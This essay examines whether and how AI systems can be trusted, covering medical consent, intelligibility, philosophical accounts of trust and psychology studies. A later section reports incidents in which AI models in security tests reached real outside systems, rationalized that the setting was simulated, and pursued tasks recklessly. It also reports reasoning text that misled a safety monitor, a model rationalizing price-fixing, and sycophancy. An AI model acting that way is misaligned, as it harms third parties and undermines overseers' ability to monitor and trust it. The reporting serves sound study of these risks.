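In medicine, LaRosa and Danks are most concerned with trust between patients and doctors, which a machine can affect even if the patient never thinks about trusting the machine. They say patients come to trust a doctor through her license, her social role, and their own experience with her.

Their example of a monitoring program shows how the effects can conflict. The program follows a patient at home and passes appropriate information to his doctor. People are often more willing to admit embarrassing things, such as skipping their medication, to a computer than to a person. The doctor may therefore learn more, order fewer tests and treat him better, which improves his experience. But he may feel that she has handed an important part of her job to a machine. Patients expect a doctor to know what they have been going through because she has talked to them, and the program weakens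 that expectation.

A medical license certifies the doctor's judgment, but the program now decides what is appropriate. Regulators can set ordinary performance standards for a function they can define by behavior, such as stitching a cut, but not for one defined by outcomes or values, because they can't list in advance the situations it will face. LaRosa and Danks think programs that perform the second kind of function need staged approval, as new drugs do. They consider it less practical to license only doctors who understand the program well enough to judge its selections.

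They propose three guidelines:

1. Doctors who use AI must have training that an independent outside group oversees, measures and approves.
2. Doctors may not use AI in a patient's care without the educated consent of the patient or caregiver. Ordinary informed consent requires only that the patient receive the relevant information, whereas educated consent requires a conversation about it and a more active form of agreement.
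3. Until the profession accepts an AI system as the standard of care, the doctor must offer a human who can do the task instead.

The training is meant to keep doctors from becoming, or seeming to become, "mere button-pushers". LaRosa and Danks would leave it to licensing bodies. They name the American Medical Association, although state medical boards license American doctors. For patient education, they would rely on insurers, led by the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. If the agency refused to pay for AI care without such education, few hospitals could afford to skip it. The FDA would regulate the AI systems themselves as medical interventions rather than devices.

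LaRosa and Danks admit that educated consent would be a substantial burden, since the technology is hard to explain. They defend the third guideline, which offers patients a human alternative until the profession accepts the system, by saying that a patient without alternatives has to decide on blind faith, as under the old paternalism. But that would still be true after the profession accepts the system, so the argument seems to support a permanent right to a human. They could reply that patients already accept many standard treatments without being offered a substitute. Good evidence and an honest conversation would then protect trust, and the human alternative would be needed only while the evidence is thin.

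### What different people need to know

Educated consent requires someone to decide what a patient should learn about a program. In *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) argue that this depends on the person's goals. In their view, intelligibility and accuracy matter only as far as they help people reach their goals, and people have goals other than accuracy. This is their reply to a simple argument that intelligibility is a luxury. According to that argument, people can understand only some of the possible models, so the best of those can't be more accurate than the best model overall and will often be less accurate.

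They distinguish three groups who need to know different things about a system, using face recognition as an example. A person the system identifies needs to know which differences in the picture would have changed the result. She doesn't need to know the algorithm, just as someone can know that a program computes *x*² − *y*² without knowing whether it squares first or multiplies (*x* − *y*) by (*x* + *y*). The official who uses the system needs to know what it is for, what a match means, and in which conditions it works. Engineers need to know the internal causes of its results so they can repair and improve it. With the methods available in 2020, engineers often couldn't find these causes in deep neural networks, but the other two groups could still learn what they needed.

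Zhou and Danks say that knowing a system's function and limits supports a richer trust than reliability does, because the user can tell whether a new case falls within the normal range. A radiologist could know these things about the cancer scanner without being able to follow its calculations, so trust based on understanding is easier to achieve than it first appears.

Zhou and Danks's account of the people affected is less satisfactory. The patient with the 15% scan could learn that a smaller shadow would have left her unflagged, but she objects to the designers' ratio of harms, which isn't an input she could have changed. They define the groups by goals rather than jobs, so they could say that a patient who wants to challenge the ratio needs the kind of knowledge that users or engineers have. If so, many affected people will need more than the minimum, especially where a system makes contestable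 choices on their behalf.

Testers also have to check whether an explanation has worked. Zhou and Danks criticize studies that ask people whether they understand a system, since people can wrongly believe that they do. A better test is whether people can use the system to reach their goals, which includes not using it where it is unreliable. By this standard, a simplified and strictly false explanation may be better than a true one if its errors concern only situations that the user will never meet. This is risky for autonomous systems, because their users can't be sure which situations they will meet. Danks also discusses explanation as a means of regulation in "Governance via Explainability", a chapter in Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2025).

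### An evaluator's questions

An evaluator who followed Danks would first ask who is supposed to trust the system and for what purpose. For the cancer scanner, a radiologist may want a second opinion on the probability of cancer, while a patient may want to know whether to have a biopsy. The evaluator would then ask in which contexts these people will rely on the system. A hospital that tested the scanner on women over fifty has learned little about how it performs on women of thirty, and a hospital that buys a different imaging machine may have changed the context without noticing.

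Finally, people need different evidence to justify their trust. A radiologist who uses only the probability needs to see that about 15% of scans rated at 15% show cancer, including among hard cases that testers chose because they expected the machine to fail. Even if the hospital can show this, a patient whose biopsy depends on the flag also needs to know how the harm of a missed cancer was weighed against the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, and whether she can change that weighting.

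## Can AI be trusted at all? Rival views and the evidence

Asking what would justify trust in a cancer scanner assumes that a scanner is the kind of thing people can trust. Some philosophers reject that assumption. Others accept some version of it but attribute trustworthiness to the institutions around a system, or set stricter conditions for trustworthiness than Danks does.

### Reliance without trust

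The philosopher Mark Ryan holds that AI can't be trustworthy, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Pedeferri's *In AI We Trust* (2021) summarizes Ryan's article of the same name. Ryan thinks that trusting someone involves expecting them to act out of goodwill or a commitment to the relationship. AI could satisfy accounts of trust that require only a good prediction, but he thinks those accounts describe only reliance.

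Ryan's main example is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but it seems wrong to say that they trust him. If he started to mistreat them, he would disappoint them without betraying them. Ryan concludes that trust depends on motives. He allows that engineers might program motives of some kind into an AI system, but he thinks it couldn't care about anyone, because caring requires the ability to feel satisfaction or suffering. However autonomous the system is, responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use it.

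A critic could add that even relying on AI calls for more caution than relying on a person. Suppose a radiologist and a program each make ten mistakes in a thousand scans. The radiologist misses only faint shadows that a colleague might also miss, while the program misses an obvious tumor because the image is slightly grainier than usual. Their error rates are equal, but the hospital knows roughly when to double-check the radiologist and has little idea when to double-check the program. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber stops thinking about the rope. If he is right, encouraging doctors to trust the program would be careless.

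The definition of trust that Danks gives with LaRosa suggests a reply to Ryan, which is reconstructed here. On that definition, expectations about a trustee's actions are enough for trust, whatever the trustee's motives. The women therefore have behavioral trust in their employer as long as the courts enforce the law. They also understand why he behaves well, so they can predict that he will stop if the courts stop enforcing it. But he gives no weight to what they care about. Danks can thus explain what is wrong with the relationship without restricting trust to beings with feelings.

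This reply gives up the close link between trust and betrayal, which theories based on goodwill or commitment explain. A patient harmed by the scanner may rightly resent somebody, but Danks's definition doesn't identify whom. Calling the scanner trustworthy might even help the people responsible escape blame. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) warn that such language can shift responsibility from developers to their systems. They cite a study of simulated drone strikes in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. The study didn't test the effect of calling an AI "trustworthy", but it shows that the worry about responsibility is realistic.

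On Ryan's view, a scanner isn't the kind of thing people can trust, which implies that it isn't the kind of thing they can distrust either. Yet a patient who distrusts a scanner because its manufacturer set it up to avoid lawsuits doesn't seem confused. Ordinary usage also supports Danks. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in how much people's behavior showed trust in artificial and human partners, but the evidence on self-reported trust was ambiguous. None of this proves Ryan wrong, since people may be making a widespread mistake. But whether or not this counts as trust, people are making themselves vulnerable to these systems and need some way to tell when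 that is wise.

### The institutions around the system

Ryan could say that the patient really distrusts the manufacturer. This suggests that the proper objects of trust are the people and institutions behind an AI system. A company can make commitments and break them, and a court can hold it to account. A patient who can't examine a scanner may still know that her hospital checks the results and would lose its license if it ignored repeated errors. Her confidence in the same scanner might be justified there but not at a clinic where nobody checks the results.

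Purves, Sturm and Madock develop a subtler version in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that the AI itself can be trustworthy, not just the people behind it, if we understand it as a complex system spread across a larger institution. To be trustworthy, it must be competent at its task, respond to the morally important facts of its situation, and publicly provide evidence that it does both. They want trustworthiness to require more than reliability but less than full moral agency.

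A program that advises a parole board would be competent if it accurately predicted reoffending. But if a court overturns one of a prisoner's earlier convictions, the program may have no way to take this into account, while a board with a working appeals process can correct the file and reconsider. On an institutional view, the program, board and appeals process together can respond to a fact that the program alone would miss. Purves and colleagues limit their account to decisions about whether someone qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment. This covers parole but not Danks's self-driving car, at least when the car is only driving.

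Danks could accept much of this, since his account already allows role-based trust in doctors and regulators. He would probably reply (this is again a reconstruction) that institutions can't replace trust in the system itself, because someone at the agency or hospital still has to judge whether it is fit for use. That person must be able to predict its behavior or understand its priorities. Institutions also act too slowly to intervene when a ball rolls into the road and a self-driving car has to react.

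However, this means that mostly specialists can have trust in AI that is based on understanding it. Everyone else depends on those specialists, and may have no independent way to tell whether they are incompetent or captured by the industry. For most of the public, Danks's account of trust in AI then becomes largely an account of trust in experts.

### Competence and alignment

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, combine trust in the machine with trust in its makers. They work for Google, which builds such assistants. They concede that trusting AI on the assumption that it has motives and commitments may be a category error. But they argue that the concept of trust still applies, because what philosophers call reliance involves law-like regularity, which opaque, autonomous systems often lack. This resembles Danks's argument from autonomy.

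Manzini and colleagues hold that an assistant is trustworthy if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user's values and interests. This requires developers who are competent and have suitable motives and commitments. They imagine an assistant whose designers have made it favor airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access, while its user thinks of it as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit the user's tastes. Every holiday might go well, so the assistant's record wouldn't reveal the problem.

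Users can't investigate all this themselves, so Manzini and colleagues call for evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, its developer's practices, and governance by outside bodies. On design, for example, developers should study how people interact with an assistant as well as what it can do. A friendly manner could help a child work with an AI tutor, but it could also lead an adult to assume that an assistant cares about him. Manzini and colleagues say that such evidence reduces the need for trust but can't eliminate it, and they treat the documentation as a signal of trustworthiness rather than proof.

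Danks would probably agree about assistants, since he told Increment that technologies should support their users' goals, not those of the company that makes them. On one reconstruction of his view, people need competence and alignment from a system that acts for them in many kinds of situations. A spelling checker only needs to be predictable, so Danks can say that Manzini and colleagues describe one kind of trustworthiness among several.

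But it may be hard to tell which kind of trust a task requires. Booking a hotel looks simple, but someone could pay to influence the choice, and a route planner could send drivers past restaurants that advertise with it. Wherever a developer's interests might conflict with the user's, a good record is weaker evidence than it appears. Danks can still say that behavioral trust is enough for some tools, but fewer than his examples suggest.

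### Do values predict better than a track record?

Danks's case for understanding trust depends on a claim about prediction, that knowing what a trustee values helps in situations its record doesn't cover. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, turned this idea into a formula. They took their two dimensions of trust from Roff and Danks and applied them to software agents that have to choose other agents to act for them. One agent's trust in another is

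*T* = *αR* + *βK*,

where *R* is trust based on past behavior, *K* is trust based on knowledge of the other agent, and *α* and *β* are weights. When there is no relevant history, *R* is zero and only *K* remains. Chhogyal and colleagues calculate *K* by counting the values the two agents share and subtracting the number of the first agent's values that conflict with the second's.

Suppose a customer values undamaged goods, honesty, low prices and punctuality. One courier shares the first two, but she also values taking her time, which conflicts with punctuality. Her score is 2 − 1 = 1. Another courier shares only punctuality and has no conflicting values, so he also scores 1. The formula ranks them equally even if the customer is sending a glass vase and cares far more about damage than delay.

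Chhogyal and colleagues also consider an agent that has to find a subcontractor, such as a carpenter who needs someone to paint a chair for a client. A cautious carpenter counts only the values that the painter shares with both the carpenter and the client. A bold one also counts values that the painter shares with just one of them. Both subtract the painter's value conflicts with either party. The model makes the idea precise but doesn't test it, because it starts from the premise that agents should trust each other more if they share more values. It also assumes that designers have explicitly programmed those values.

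A modern AI model's values emerge from training rather than from a written list, and the developer has to work out what they are. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. At first sight, the incidents look like a clear example of Danks's point that AI systems are often bad at working out which context they are in, and Anthropic's first explanation was similar.

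Anthropic changed its view after a fuller investigation. One model correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed without checking that the exercise covered it. Another repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify their actions, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm.

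Having the wrong priorities can sometimes cause someone to misread a context. A courier who badly wants to finish her round, for example, may persuade herself that a flooded road is passable. If a model's priorities can similarly affect how it interprets its surroundings, better perception alone won't solve the problem Danks describes.

The incidents support Danks's view of track records. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, and none had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. But Anthropic hadn't foreseen it from what it knew of the models' values either. It had already seen milder forms of both faults. In a business test, another Claude model had rationalized price-fixing after calling the practice unethical, so a model's stated values can be a poor guide to its conduct.

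If developers infer a model's values mainly from its behavior, their knowledge of those values is a generalization from its record and may have the same gaps as the record. The generalization can still be useful, because someone who knew that a model put finishing its task ahead of avoiding harm could have predicted trouble in a setting that no test had covered. But it is hard to know this with enough confidence beforehand.

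Developers would depend less on a model's behavior if they could read its reasons directly. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside AI models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering.

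One of Lindsey's reasons is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Written reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic found that a monitor reading it would have missed the company's most worrying incident, because the model's text led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models said.

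Researchers are therefore trying to inspect a model's internal workings as well as its output. In the most worrying incident, this inspection gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This is some progress toward knowing why a model acts as it does, but people still understand a model's reasons much less well than a friend's.

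Knowing a model's values probably predicts its conduct in new settings better than knowing its record, but people only partly know the values of the most capable AI models. Partial knowledge is more useful for withholding trust than for granting it. Clear evidence of recklessness is a good reason to keep a model away from systems it could damage, but a lack of such evidence may mean only that nobody has run the right test. Anthropic thinks these behaviors are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. If so, a user who wants help with a letter can reasonably rely on the model's record with letters.

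### Do people trust on the basis of values?

Whether people base their trust on values is a question for psychology. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) studied the aspect of trust that Roff and Danks connect with values and beliefs. Their 89 participants, aged 22 to 32, filled in a questionnaire that ranked ten values, such as security and achievement. The researchers designed five chatbot agents for each participant. The first promoted the participant's top two values, the second the next two, and so on.

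In the experiment's scenario, each participant had to enter a building to rescue a hostage. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but each added different advice to express its values. Participants rated how similar each agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it. The two ratings correlated at 0.46, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust (*r*² = 0.308). More than 72% of participants chose to take the agent they had ranked highest on both similarity and trust.

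However, the attempt to control similarity failed. Participants rated the second and third agents as more similar to themselves than the first, which was meant to be the closest match. The result is therefore a correlation, and people who liked an agent's advice may have concluded that it shared their values. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that the scenario was partly responsible, because someone may care most about independence in life generally but more about security during a hostage rescue. If they are right, a trustor needs to know which of a trustee's values matter for the task, which fits Danks's view that the right kind of trustworthiness depends on the goal. The experiment can't show whether values matter more than competence, because all the agents gave the same factual information.

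In October 2023, Lieutenant Colonel Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in military AI, and he described the results for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Each officer read nine scenarios about a hypothetical war and rated their trust in working with an AI technology from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology and its use across the scenarios. Officers trusted the technology more when it was nonlethal, precise and under human supervision, and when it kept civilian casualties low, protected friendly forces, helped the mission and complied with international law.

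In November, he extended the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They were more trusting than the senior officers, and more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission. Neither result generalizes to the whole US military, because the officers were a convenience sample and the scenarios were hypothetical.

The officers clearly cared about moral matters, but the features Lushenko reports concern a weapon's performance, use, effects and oversight, not its own priorities. An officer could trust a weapon because it kills few civilians, even if the officer doesn't know why it kills so few. The survey therefore supports the idea that soldiers' values affect their trust, but it doesn't show that they need the deeper understanding Roff and Danks want them to have. The importance of international law also fits the view that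 people place their trust partly in institutions.

The 2026 review by Everett and colleagues covers far more research. It finds that people's trust in AI depends on both how well they think a system performs and how moral they think it is, and that the balance varies by system. In a preprint that covered 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps, and morality was stronger for autonomous killer drones. This psychological finding roughly parallels Danks's claim that different uses call for different kinds of trustworthiness. Cars fit his account less well, because a meta-analysis found that performance predicted trust in automated vehicles more strongly than it predicted trust in social robots and chatbots. Passengers may therefore be content with behavioral trust where Danks thinks they need more.

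Shared values can matter for trust, but they don't always increase it. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) includes a simulation in which a person and a robot each give some weight to avoiding danger. When their values differed, trust stayed high if there was little danger but fell if there was a lot. When both were extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their values matched. In safer conditions, caution often left the simulated person worse off in the short run, so the robot seemed too careful. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) reports a simulation in which pairs of AI agents with more similar values gave each other higher trust scores. Those agents run on language models, which learn from human writing, so the result may only reflect how people write about trust.

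Trust based on shared values may not be warranted. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians, and are less likely to call an unfair AI decision unjust when they benefit from it. A car that puts its passengers first may well match a passenger's priorities, but that gives pedestrians no reason to trust it.

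A system can also seem to share a person's values when it doesn't. *I Don't Know* (2026) cites tentative experimental evidence that people trust AI more appropriately when its values resemble theirs. But it also discusses sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which often makes their answers less accurate. A chatbot that echoes a patient's dislike of biopsies may seem to share her values while giving her bad advice. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people judged sycophantic AI to be more intelligent and moral.

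Understanding AI better sometimes rightly lowers trust in it. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that, among university students, trust in the chatbot was higher for those who used it more and lower for those who better understood how language models work. The study can't establish causation, since people who already trust a chatbot may use it more. One postgraduate in biomedical AI trusted ChatGPT to correct grammar but became less confident in it when a task involved references. Zhou and Danks would hope for this attitude, because he knows roughly where the system stops being reliable.

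Danks doesn't think AI has generally earned trust, and said in a 2025 interview with UC San Diego that "we probably shouldn't trust many of these systems right now". He was surprised by how willing people were to experiment with AI, at least when little was at stake, but thought they often didn't come to trust it or keep using it. Most students in the ChatGPT study reported moderate to strong trust, which suggests that experimenting sometimes does lead to trust. If the human-robot simulation is a fair guide, a difference in values is also least likely to reduce trust when the experiments are harmless. Someone who has enjoyed planning dinners with a chatbot for a year therefore has little evidence about whether to let it manage their savings.
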